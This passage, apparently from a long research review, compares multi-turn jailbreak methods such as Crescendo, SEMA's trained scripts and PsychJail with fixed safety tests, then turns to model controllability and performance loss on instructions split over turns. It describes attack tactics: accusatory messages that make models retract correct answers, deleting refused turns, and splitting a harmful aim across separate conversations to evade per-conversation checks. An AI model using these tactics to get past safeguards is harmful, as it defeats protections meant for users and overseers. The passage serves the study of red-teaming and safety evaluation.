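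Judges also disagree outside this benchmark. On the small DeepSeek model, Song and colleagues' own conversations had a success rate of 83% according to Llama Guard and 27% according to GPT-4o mini. People who checked a sample of the replies agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with the GPT judge 13% of the time. But on replies from GPT-4.1 mini, they agreed with Llama Guard 79% of the time and with the GPT judge 91% of the time. No single judge was reliable across models, and requiring several to agree, as Zhang and colleagues do, reduces false successes but misses more real ones.

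Using a panel of judges doesn't reduce the number of chances an attacker gets, either. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a conversation runs for up to ten rounds and ends in success at the first round in which the judges reach a consensus. A round counts towards the ten even if the attacking model refuses to write a message and the target receives nothing.

### What the ranking says about adapting

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the two online methods rank first and second on all four models. On GPT-5, the percentages under both limits correspond to 40 and 29 requests for the online methods, and 18, 17 and 12 for the offline ones. Taken alone, the gap between 29 and 18 could be chance. On the smaller Llama model, the weaker online method led the best offline one by only 39.0% to 34.6%. The lead is clearer on GPT-4o, where the online methods scored 67.3% and 59.8% and the offline ones 44.7%, 19.5% and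 17.6%.

However, the methods differ in their judges as well as in the timing of their messages. Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door are guided by their own judges, which are the permissive ones. If such a judge accepts half an answer, the method may stop there, even though its remaining calls could have produced an answer that all three judges would accept. Crescendo and X-Teaming are guided by a stricter judge with a five-point scale. Some of their advantage may therefore come from a better test of when to stop.

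ActorBreaker is the closest match to Crescendo. Both use the same kind of judge and similar rules for rewording a message and reacting to a refusal. Crescendo writes its messages during the conversation from one general strategy, while ActorBreaker plans beforehand and generates a new strategy for each request. Under both limits, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests on GPT-4o, compared with 19.5% for ActorBreaker. The rates were 18.3% and 10.7% on GPT-5, 63.5% and 17.6% on the larger Llama, and 45.9% and 18.9% on the smaller one. This is the benchmark's strongest evidence that adapting helps, but ActorBreaker may simply write worse messages, and the limits prevent it from switching to another strategy.

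Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between methods. Replacing only Crescendo's prompt generator with another method's lowered the success rate substantially, while changes to the other parts mattered less. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because a generator that writes prompts during the conversation can make better use of the target's replies. But the generators also differ in their instructions and examples, so the swap doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Combining Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's rules for rewording and retrying outperformed both original methods on 19 of 21 models.

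A last test examined whether an attacker needs many different strategies. X-Teaming drew a new strategy from its pool for each run, while Crescendo's generator kept the same one and relied on a high temperature to make its runs differ, with everything else held the same. Crescendo's generator got most of its successes in the first few runs and X-Teaming's improved more slowly, but they ended up at about the same level. Given enough runs, randomly varying one strategy therefore worked about as well as using a pool of strategies. Each run was itself adaptive, so the result isn't evidence against reading the replies, but it does show again how much an attacker gains by trying several times.

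### A trained script

The strongest evidence for scripts comes from *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026), which trained a language model to write all the messages of a conversation before the target replied to any of them. These messages stay fixed during the attack, whereas the planners in MT-JailBench can still rewrite theirs.

They had two reasons for ignoring the replies. An adaptive attacker has to search combinations of messages and replies, whose number grows rapidly with each turn, while choosing a script only means searching the possible lists of messages. Reading the replies can also lead an attacker away from the original goal, whereas a script's last message is written in advance. Suppose a user wants the film chatbot to give away an ending, and the chatbot turns the conversation to the director's style. An adaptive user may follow up on that and end up discussing lighting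 several turns later. Feng and colleagues call this intent drift.

This doesn't contradict the textbook result on feedback rules and fixed plans. That result compares the best of each kind, and the rule a real attacker uses may not be the best one.

The table shows success rates for one attempt at each of the 520 requests in AdvBench. Jigsaw Puzzles, which splits a request into pieces, is also a script.

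| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 79.9% | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| Crescendo | 36.0% | 35.2% | 48.5% |
| X-Teaming | 39.4% | 24.2% | 44.2% |
| Jigsaw Puzzles | 22.9% | 36.7% | 58.7% |

On average, the trained script succeeded on 80% of the requests and Crescendo on 40%. The script had been trained on 80% of the AdvBench requests, but on HarmBench, which was not used in training, it still averaged 75% to Crescendo's 41%. Memorising requests therefore can't explain much of its lead.

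The adaptive methods were at a disadvantage, though. Feng and colleagues let Crescendo adapt to GPT-4.1 mini and X-Teaming to GPT-4o, whichever model they were testing. Crescendo's messages in the first two columns, and X-Teaming's in all three, were therefore shaped by a different model's replies and were in effect scripts too. Only Crescendo on GPT-4.1 mini had adapted to its target, and there the trained script still led by 83% to 49%.

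The script's lead was smaller on GPT-oss-20B, the most resistant model tested. On HarmBench, the script and Crescendo both scored 15.1% with one judge, while with another the script scored 39.0% and Crescendo 35.2%. Crescendo had again adapted to GPT-4.1 mini instead of GPT-oss-20B, so an attacker that adapted to GPT-oss-20B itself might well have beaten the script.

The trained script also had help that Crescendo lacked. During training, the attacker wrote many scripts, a program ran them against Llama 3.1 8B, and the attacker learned from a judge's score of the last reply, though it saw no replies in the test. No adaptive attacker in these experiments received as much training, and Feng and colleagues list efficient closed-loop attackers as future work. Their result shows that a good script can beat a mediocre adaptive attacker by a wide margin, but not how a script would compare with an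 equally well-trained adaptive attacker.

Two further results suggest that these scripts depend little on the details of the replies. Of the scripts that worked on Llama 3.1 8B, 91% also worked on GPT-4.1 mini, although the two models presumably worded their answers differently. In the terms of the quiz example, the same next message seems to have fitted most of the replies. And when Feng and colleagues trained attackers with a maximum of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 turns, success against Qwen2.5 3B rose up to seven turns and then fell. Extra turns therefore helped without any feedback. (The total length of the scripts followed the same curve, so part of the benefit may come from longer text. Feng and colleagues think the fall at ten turns reflects the limits of their attacker, which had only 3 billion parameters.)

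### The same messages, sent blind

All these comparisons use different messages for each method, so a difference in success rate may come from how well the messages are written rather than from adaptation. A direct test would keep the messages the same. A controller would hold an adaptive conversation with a model, and a program would then send the controller's messages, in the same order, to a fresh copy of that model, regardless of its replies. The same judge would score both conversations. None of the studies above did this.

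In the formality example, the controller's request for a more formal story would still suit a fresh copy that opened at 60%, but not one that opened at 90%. The success rate of the blind copies would measure how often the old messages fit the new replies.

The program would have to resend the failed conversations as well as the successful ones. Suppose the model gives way half the time whatever the controller does. If the program resent only the successes, about 50% would succeed again, compared with 100% originally, and feedback would appear to have doubled the success rate. If it resent every conversation, both rates would be about 50%.

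If the program resends only the messages that remained in the context at the end, it still benefits from the controller's decision to delete the refused ones, which depended on the replies. Repeating the test with the refused messages included would show how much deleting them helps. Both sides also need the same scoring rule.

If the two success rates were equal, the advantage of the adaptive conversation would have to come from its wording and number of turns, and recorded conversations would make an adequate safety test. If the blind copies did worse, the gap would be the value of having seen the replies. That gap would still overstate the advantage of adapting over scripts in general, because the blind copies' success rate is an average over scripts the controller could have produced, and the best of those would do at least as well.

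Some existing figures approximate this test, but they come from sending the messages to a different model. Crescendo's messages, adapted to GPT-4.1 mini, scored 12 to 13 points lower on the two small models in Feng and colleagues' table than on GPT-4.1 mini. The drop could come from losing the feedback, or those models may be harder for Crescendo. When Ha and colleagues sent the human testers' recorded messages to four other models, the conversations still succeeded 67% to 89% of the time. Song and colleagues got only 29% to 49% from the same collection, with Llama Guard as the judge and a different set of five models.

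The test would need more conversations than most of these studies ran. Telling a 50% success rate from a 40% one, with the usual 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, takes almost 400 independent conversations for each method. A study using HarmBench's 159 requests would have to run each one several times.

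## Learning from repeated attempts

A controller can also learn from finished conversations and use the lesson in a new chat, as with the reworded request for a formal story in the first section. A person remembers the lesson, while a program stores it in its weights or notes.

A method can use feedback within an attempt, between attempts, both or neither:

| | Each attempt starts from scratch | Finished attempts improve the next one |
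|---|---|---|
| Ignores replies during an attempt | A prompt or script written once and sent | Automated prompt search, or SEMA's trained scripts |
| Reads replies during an attempt | A single Crescendo run | An attacker model trained on its own past conversations |

Feedback from earlier attempts helps only if what worked before still works. In the quiz example, the log of an old game is useless if the host draws new questions. But language models have persistent weaknesses that a trained attacker can find.

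### Three sources of test messages

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind and Stanford, studied how best to find messages that make a model misbehave in conversation in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*. (This is a different group from the Huang and colleagues who studied how models rely on their own replies.) Huang, Zhang and colleagues sort methods into three families by how each uses the target model.

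Methods that use only prior knowledge give every target the same test, because they don't use the target's responses to choose messages. Examples include using published benchmarks and asking a language model to write difficult messages.

Methods with offline interaction learn from exchanges they didn't choose. Huang and colleagues took 140,000 conversations from a public log, collected the target's replies, and trained a small model to take a reply and produce a message that might have caused it. A tester who wants the target to say "I made a mistake" can give the small model that sentence and get back a message likely to lead to it.

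Methods with online interaction send their own messages to the target, see how well each one does, and improve. This is feedback between attempts.

Their categories don't match the table above. They count an ordinary adaptive conversation as offline. The controller reads the earlier replies before writing its next message, but it doesn't find out how well that message works before committing to it.

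### Training on a tennis question

The online attacker is Qwen3-4B, a small chat model. In one of the three tasks, its instructions are to convince the target that a correct answer is wrong. Training starts from a question that the target has already answered, such as who won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open. The attacker writes 32 alternative next messages, and a program adds each one to a separate copy of the conversation. The program then scores each message by the probability that the target would reply "I made a mistake".

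The training step compares each score with the average of the 32. It then changes the attacker's weights so that messages like the above-average ones become more likely and messages like the below-average ones less likely. Three passes through the 73 questions take at most 73 × 32 × 3, or about 7,000, calls to the target.

The score is graded, so the attacker also learns from failed attempts. A message that raises the probability of an admission from 1% to 5% counts as progress, even though the target would still almost always stand by its answer. This scoring requires access to the target's probabilities, which a tester of a commercial model may not have.

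In the two-message version, the attacker writes a message, the target replies, the attacker writes another, and the target replies again. In one conversation, the target, Qwen3-8B, correctly answered that Novak Djokovic had won. The attacker claimed that three sources disagreed and that it no longer trusted the model. Qwen3-8B apologised for the confusion but repeated that Djokovic had won. The attacker then falsely claimed that the model had just admitted its error, said that the official website named Alexander Zverev as the winner, and demanded an apology. This time the model wrote "I made a mistake", agreed that Zverev had won, and invented a score for the final.

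### What practice added

The other two tasks were to make the target forget a preference the user stated earlier, such as a dietary restriction, and to make it produce forbidden text from a standard list of 574 harmful sentences. Huang and colleagues report average success rates of 45% for giving up a correct answer, 19% for forgetting a preference and 77% for producing forbidden text, on five open models from 2024 and 2025. These averages use the better of the one-message and two-message attackers on each model. On the same three tasks, the one-message attacker alone averaged 42%, 15% and 77%, and the two-message attacker averaged 39%, 19% and 35%.

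The clearest evidence that the gain comes from training is a control in which the same Qwen3-4B had the same instructions but no training. It got the targets to give up a correct answer only 1% to 3% of the time, compared with 18% to 58% for the trained one-message attacker. On forbidden text, it succeeded 2% to 7% of the time, compared with 60% to 96% for the trained one-message attacker.

The attackers trained on the same 73 questions that Huang and colleagues used to score them. The overlap matters less than it would in an exam, because the attacker seems to learn a tactic more than the questions. Attackers trained on only one question succeeded on an average of about 30% of the full set against Mistral 7B, though the result varied a lot with the choice of question.

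The tactics are simple. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the one-message attacker always ended up telling the model that it was wrong and had to acknowledge the mistake. Against Mistral 7B, the attacker calmly stated a different answer in the same format as the original. The messages in the published benchmark are more polite, and about 85% of them either suggest another answer as a question or mention having heard something else. The newer models seem to have learned to resist polite doubt but not a direct accusation.

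Over thousands of attempts, the attacker mostly learned to send messages that fit almost any reply, so it doesn't need to read what the target has said. Against Qwen3-8B, the two-message attacker did quote the target's last answer, but it put the quotation into the same sentence pattern in every conversation.

An attacker that learns from a score also learns to exploit the score's weaknesses. For example, a score that checks for a forbidden sentence also counts replies that repeat the sentence in order to condemn it. The trained one-message attacker got Llama 3.1 8B to include the forbidden sentence in 91% of its replies, but a judge counted only 60% as harmful.

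### One message or two

The table shows success rates for attackers trained to write one or two messages. Only the forbidden-text task compares a single prompt with a conversation. The other two tasks start from an existing exchange, so for them "one message" means one new message at the end of that exchange.

| Target model | Correct answer given up: one | Two | Preference forgotten: one | Two | Forbidden text: one | Two |
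|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 58.0% | 35.6% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.1% | 51.6% | 18.7% | 22.2% | 59.5% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.6% | 42.0% | 15.3% | 20.0% | 74.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.2% | 43.8% | 10.8% | 13.2% | 96.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.3% | 20.6% | 11.8% | 16.2% | 89.1% | 28.3% |

On forbidden text, the learned single prompt did better than two messages on four of the five models, by 41 to 66 points, and the two were level on Mistral 7B. On forgotten preferences, two messages did better on every model, by 2 to 9 points. Neither method was consistently better at getting a model to give up a correct answer.

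In the preference task, an extra message can put more text between a user's stated preference and a later request. In one example, a user had mentioned a shellfish allergy. The attacker asked about trends in sustainable seafood farming and then about seafood dishes that are easy to cook at home, and Qwen3-8B suggested garlic butter shrimp. A script could have asked the same questions, since neither depends on the model's replies.

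Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for why extra turns usually made training less efficient. One is that credit for success is harder to assign. The training step gives every message in a conversation the same credit, so in the tennis example the message that failed got as much credit as the one that worked. The program also tries 32 different opening messages but only one continuation of each. It never compares two second messages after the same opening, which would be the most direct way to measure what the second message contributes.

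The other explanation is that an untrained attacker tends to ask directly for the output it is trying to get. It rarely tries an opening that moves away from the goal at first but helps reach it later, so training has few examples of such openings to reinforce.

We can't infer much from either explanation about what two messages could achieve in principle. An attacker with two messages could open with small talk and then send the prompt that works on Qwen3-14B 96% of the time. Unless the small talk made the model more likely to resist, this would succeed far more than 30% of the time. The 30% is therefore what this training achieved with this much effort, and a longer or better-designed run might do better. Huang and colleagues tested attackers with one, two or three new messages, giving each the same number of passes through the training questions. Success against Mistral 7B fell with each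 added message, but longer conversations have many more possibilities to search, so the same amount of training covers a smaller part of them.

The attacker, Qwen3-4B, also usually went back to writing like an assistant after about two turns of playing the user. This is a limit of one small model, not of conversation as a method.

### Success in the first turn

A later attacker that could use more turns also succeeded mostly with its opening message. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that trained SEMA, trained a small model to hold conversations of up to five turns, reading each reply before writing the next message. Against four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it succeeded on 80% to 94% of 543 requests, and on 63% to 71% with its first message alone. The median success came on the first turn, and the average was between turns 1.20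 and 1.37. Somewhere between two-thirds and five-sixths of its successes therefore needed only a single prompt.

The researchers trained the attacker to succeed quickly by dividing the judge's score by the turn number, so a success in the second turn earned half the reward of the same success in the first. When they removed this rule, successes came later, and the success rate on Qwen2.5 7B fell slightly, from 93.0% to 90.4%. The original timing therefore shows that early success was usually possible on these models, but not that an attacker without this incentive would aim for it.

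Later turns still mattered for some targets. On Mistral 7B, a second message raised success from 63% to 91%. The gain could come from having read the first reply, or simply from having a second try.

The researchers also took the conversations that had succeeded against each model and replayed them without changes on the other three. These replays worked 41% to 67% of the time, depending on the original target. When the attackers trained on each model held live conversations with the other three, they succeeded 57% to 85% of the time, 16 to 23 points more for every original target. The live test was harder in one respect, because it included every request, while the replays included only requests that had already worked once.

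These replays come close to the missing test, in which the same messages are sent without reading the replies, but they went to a different model. The gap probably overstates the benefit of reading the replies. After an early success, most of the attacker's remaining messages were follow-ups to a model that had already complied, which are a poor response to a model that has just refused. A script written to handle refusals might do better.

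### How fixed tests go stale

Most safety tests are built from inputs that once made a model fail, and newer models tend to pass them. MT-Bench-101, the source of the 73 questions, came out in February 2024. Its fixed messages still got Mistral 7B to abandon a correct answer 21% of the time, but the rate was zero for three of the four newer models and 1% for the other. The trained attackers found failures in all four newer models, which a tester using only the benchmark would have concluded no longer had the problem.

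Huang and colleagues' general claim that fixed tests find few or no failures in newer models doesn't hold for all their tasks. On the forgotten-preferences task, the fixed tests succeeded on 40%, 40% and 35% of the questions for the three smaller models, while the trained two-message attacker succeeded on 20% to 25%. The fixed tests fell behind only on the two larger Qwen models, at 5% each. The task had only 20 questions, so 5% is a single question and the comparison is rough. Still, a good fixed test can beat a trained attacker until models improve enough to pass it.

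Developers' own tests have become less informative in the same way. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, gives results for two fixed sets of planted instructions like those the web-browsing agents met. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. On one set, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for GPT-5.5. On a harder set, it rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had retired both sets because recent models had saturated them. A perfect score on such a test could mean that the model resists planted instructions in general, or that it has learned to recognise these ones.

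Fixed prompt sets can also make progress look larger than it is. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled a set of adversarial prompts from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. Those older models do worse on it, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were built to beat them. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist the attackers used in its training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker whose output was not in the training data. This tests generalisation better, but the prompts still don't change in response to Astra's answers. Published defences have often failed against testers who adapt to them, as the hardened versions of Llama 3 8B did against the human red-teamers.

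### Fixed and adaptive tests side by side

The GPT-5.6 card allows a comparison of fixed and adaptive conversations in one area, replies to users at risk of self-harm. One test uses a fixed set of difficult conversations. In the other, a simulated user writes each message in response to the model, so the conversation can differ between models. OpenAI calls the simulated conversations a more rigorous test than its earlier static multi-turn ones. The table shows the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy.

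| Model | Fixed conversations | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.5% | 85.6% |

Every model did worse with simulated users than on the fixed set, by 0.6 to 8.9 points. Part of that drop could come from the scoring, because the fixed test checks only the last reply of each conversation and the simulated one checks every reply. The newest model did better than GPT-5.5 on the fixed set but 1.2 points worse with simulated users, a difference that could well be noise. OpenAI built both tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, so neither measures how often such failures happen in normal use.

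Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows a wider gap between single messages and conversations. For the conversations, policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user and tries to steer gradually towards something harmful. On child safety, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt handled 99.90% of single harmful requests safely, but it behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of the conversations. Four other recent Claude models scored at least 99.95% on the single requests and 86% to 89% on the conversations.

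The two tests differ in more than feedback, since the model has more turns in which to go wrong in a conversation, and conversations are graded by their own rules. With the instructions Anthropic adds in its chat application, the model behaved appropriately in all the child-safety conversations, so a few paragraphs of fixed text at the start of the context closed the gap.

Some tests now let attackers use feedback both within and between attempts. OpenAI's adaptive attackers probe the model, react to its answers and change their strategy over several turns. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this measure, against attackers very different from those used in its training. According to the GPT-5.6 card, results at large budgets are noisier because the grader also has to be right every time. If a grader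 wrongly flags 1% of harmless attempts, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model would fail a 50-attempt test about 39% of the time.

Anthropic's automated attacker for security tasks may call the model up to 400 times. It finds out when a safeguard has blocked it and can rewind the conversation to an earlier point to try something else. Like the refusals that Crescendo deletes, the blocked attempt then disappears from the model's conversation but stays in the attacker's record.

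Fable 5.1 held up about as well as its predecessor, Fable 5, against this attacker. Adaptive attackers from outside the company also had limited success. An automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, trained on a range of red-teaming strategies, got useful information on 2 of 200 questions. Another firm spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working result from Fable 5.1 alone. It got furthest by splitting a task into smaller requests that the model's policy allows. In one case it sent some of these requests in new conversations, so no single conversation contained the whole aim, and a test that scores one conversation at a time would have found nothing wrong.

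## Steering towards a target in ordinary conversation

Most people who steer a language model want only things it would not refuse, such as a hundred-word summary or a letter slightly less stiff than the first draft. Their only difficulty is that the model misses the target. Cheng and colleagues define the dialogue process to allow for any measurable output, and they also tested how well small models can hit a requested value of a simple property such as formality or word length.

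### Controllability, calibration and overshoot

A reachable set is defined for one starting point, whereas controllability requires the same outputs to be reachable from every starting point. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues require this only for a share of at least 1 − α of the starting points. With α = 0.1, a formality of 50% is in the controllable set if it can be reached from at least 90% of conversation openings.

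Calibration means that the output matches the request, and a model can be controllable without it. If someone asks for a 30% formal story and gets a 70% formal one, the model can still reach 70%. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced pictures at every level of colour saturation, but the levels had almost no correlation with the ones requested. Conversely, SmolLM3-3B, a small language model, usually gave an odd or even number as requested but failed the test of controllability, apparently because its success depended on how the conversation had opened.

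Overshoot is a correction that goes past the target, as when someone finds the shower too cold, turns the tap and scalds themselves. A well-designed feedback loop gets closer to the target with each correction, but a badly designed one can keep overshooting on alternate sides indefinitely, even though every correction is in the right direction.

### How many conversations a test needs

Cheng and colleagues treat the model as a black box, so they can only sample conversations and observe the outputs. For formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, they accept an error of 0.1, which divides the scale into N = 10 bins. If a randomly chosen conversation ends in a given bin with probability at least p, then m independent conversations all miss that bin with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. Adding these bounds over N such bins shows that the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping this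 below δ gives the earlier figure of 104 conversations for ten bins, with p and δ both at 0.05. A finer scale of 100 bins needs only 149 conversations, but reaching rarer outputs takes many more. With ten bins and p = 0.01, the number rises to 528.

All this covers one start. To estimate what is controllable, they repeat the procedure from k random starts and keep only the bins that every start reached. A bin that fewer than 1 − α of the starts can reach will survive k rounds with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ, and from this they derive

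k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α),

where ε limits how much the estimate wrongly includes and δ_C is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1 and the other two at 0.05, that makes 57 starts. The 57 estimates also have to be right together, and at 95% confidence each, the guarantee for all of them would shrink to about 5%. For 90% confidence overall, each start needs 181 conversations instead of 104. One model and one property then take about 10,300 conversations.

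### Three small models and a number

In the formality test, each conversation began with an opening line written by another model. A program then prompted the model for a story with a random degree of formality and corrected each miss as in the run with the woman at the station, for up to five replies in all. The test used SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B at temperature zero. In half of the tests, including the station run, the first prompt also contained five sample sentences with formality from 0% to 100%.

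Without the samples, none of the three models was controllable over the whole range within five turns. Their range widened from turn to turn, but all three tended towards formal text. With the samples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Qwen3-4B typically ended about 9 points from the request.

For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, the first reply with five scored examples in the prompt covered more of the range than the fifth reply with feedback but no examples. For SmolLM3-3B, the reverse was true. Each correction also pairs a text with its score, so by the fifth reply a model without examples has four scored texts in its context. But those are its own attempts, which probably cluster at the formal end, whereas the examples are spread evenly over the scale. Qwen3-4B tended to pick the example closest to the requested number and change a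 word or two.

The conversations also overshot, most visibly when Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B had the samples, although the feedback always included the size of the error. Others got stuck. In one run the program asked Qwen3-4B for 96.31%, and the first four replies scored 99.72%, 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%. The model heard each time that it had been too formal, and its fifth reply repeated the second word for word. (With an accepted error of ten points, all of these would count as having reached the target.)

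Cheng and colleagues deliberately leave aside how to design a good controller, so these results don't show the best that feedback could do. Their program follows one rule. At temperature zero, the opening line and a single requested number determine the whole conversation, so the set of permitted inputs is tiny. They also checked by hand that some input produces a story at 0% and another produces one at 100%. A better controller might have requested 85% when the model's results were always too high, which is roughly how engineers correct a steady error. Or it could have quoted the last sentence back and requested one plainer word. Such a controller might well have covered the whole range with all three models, which could have changed the comparison between examples and feedback.

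In tests without samples, the controllable range grew with model size across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model still missed the requested formality by about 25 points on average, compared with the 33 points expected from stories with random formality.

The ranking of the models also changed with the task. When the target was average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18%, and Qwen3-4B, the best at formality, only 7%. For long words, it often produced stock sentences like the one about the quick brown fox. These models are very small by current standards, and the best of the 19 that Jiang and colleagues tested in their revision loop met exact requirements 99.8% of the time.

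### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A formality request specifies a single number, but most real requests have several parts, and people often supply them one at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when this happens. They took about 600 instructions for six kinds of task from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces. One arithmetic problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user asks how long it will be before the boy is ready, then mentions his sister, the rate, the total and the melting in separate messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three hours instead of the correct five.

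Fifteen models received each instruction in three forms: the original text, all the pieces as a list in one message, and one piece per turn. In the last form GPT-4o mini played the user. It knew all the pieces and chose whichever fitted best after each reply. With ten runs of everything, this came to more than 200,000 conversations. The scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100, are fairly typical:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
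|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came in pieces, one per turn. When the same pieces came as a list in one message, models kept 95.1% of the original score, so splitting and rewording the instructions caused very little of the loss.

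A shortage of attempts also can't explain why the conversations did much worse. In many red-teaming comparisons, conversation looks better than it should because every reply is another chance to succeed. The conversations had that advantage here too, since on tasks with a right answer they ended in success as soon as the model gave it.

Laban and colleagues compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of ten scores for each instruction. When models received the instruction in pieces instead of in a single prompt, the 90th percentile fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between the two percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. So a model could usually still solve a problem given in pieces, but was much less likely to on any one run.

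Lowering the temperature hardly helped when the request was given in pieces over a conversation. The gap between GPT-4o's runs was still about 30 points, even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature zero, compared with 2.8 points for a single prompt. Small differences between supposedly identical runs do little harm in one reply, but in a conversation an early change of wording affects everything that follows.

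### Early answers that persist

Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to models answering too soon. The model fills the gaps in a half-stated problem with assumptions, proposes a full solution, and then builds on that solution when the user supplies the missing facts. In the code and arithmetic tasks, scores averaged 31 points when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it made it in the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so easier problems or better models could explain part of that difference.

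A cleaner test compared much the same final request with and without the earlier conversation. On four of the tasks, the simulated user ended the conversation with a message that restated every piece of the request. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when much the same list was the only message in the chat. The history, which includes the model's own wrong answers, thus lowered the score by 14 points for GPT-4o and 18 for GPT-4o mini. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn is more practical, because a real user doesn't know which message will be the last, but it raised GPT-4o's score only to 65.3.

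Translation was the exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did no worse when they received a German document two sentences at a time than when they received it all at once. A translated sentence stays correct when the next one arrives, whereas the earlier answer about snowballs becomes wrong when the model is told that they melt. The number of turns therefore seems to matter less than whether new information invalidates what the model has already written.

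### Unclear users or unreliable models

The simulated user's job was to supply the next piece, and it mostly didn't object when the model had guessed wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, think this is the real problem. In their view, it is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful to give a provisional answer, and the model then takes the user's next piece as agreement with its guess.

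Liu and colleagues' remedy is a second language model placed between the user and the main model. It reads the conversation so far and rewrites it as one explicit request, which the main model answers. The second model follows a few rules written by another model, which compared failed conversations with successful single prompts for five instructions per task. Liu and colleagues tested this on the four tasks with a definite right answer. They presented the pieces of each instruction in a fixed, logical order, whereas in the original study the simulated user chose which piece came next.

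| Model | Whole instruction at once | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The four separate scores for GPT-5.2 average 91.1, so the 92.7 may be a slip, but it makes little difference.) The rewriting recovered 55% to 62% of the loss. An ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o mini's score from 53.6 to only 54.7, and a memory system that stores facts about the user raised it to 56.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble working out what the user meant and had not forgotten anything.

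The experiment supports that conclusion better than their theory does. They argue that the user's messages leave out information, so neither larger models nor better training can close the gap. This is true in the early turns, but by the last turn the user has supplied every piece, and in the original study those same pieces in one message were enough for 95% of the full score. GPT-4o mini scored 84.4 with a plain list in that study, about ten points more than with the learned rewriting, although the two setups differ slightly. The rewriting model learned, among other rules, to take facts only from the user's messages and ignore the replies. Removing the wrong answers in those replies may be a good part of why the rewriting works.

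Training also helps more than their theory allows. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trains a model to hold back during the middle turns and then answer as it would have if the complete instruction had come in one message, with no other source of right answers. Llama 3.1 8B's score on instructions given in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, and the paper calls this kind of failure "largely closeable". The test sets have only about a hundred instructions per task, but the improvement is well outside the margin of error.

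### Results on newer models

Laban's study won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in April 2026. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee discussed the age of the models but judged that the conclusions still applied to the latest ones. By then Laban had repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Most of the improvement came in Python programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

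The loss is smaller for questions with short factual answers. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) gave ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, 750 questions that require several linked facts, revealing the clues one at a time. The average score fell by 17% without a search system. With one, it fell by 11.7%, or by 16.3% if the system searched using only the user's latest message. Laban and colleagues had expected a smaller loss on such questions than on tasks in which the model has to keep revising a long answer. The search method that scored best on complete questions also lost the most points, and pairing it with the strongest language model did not change this.

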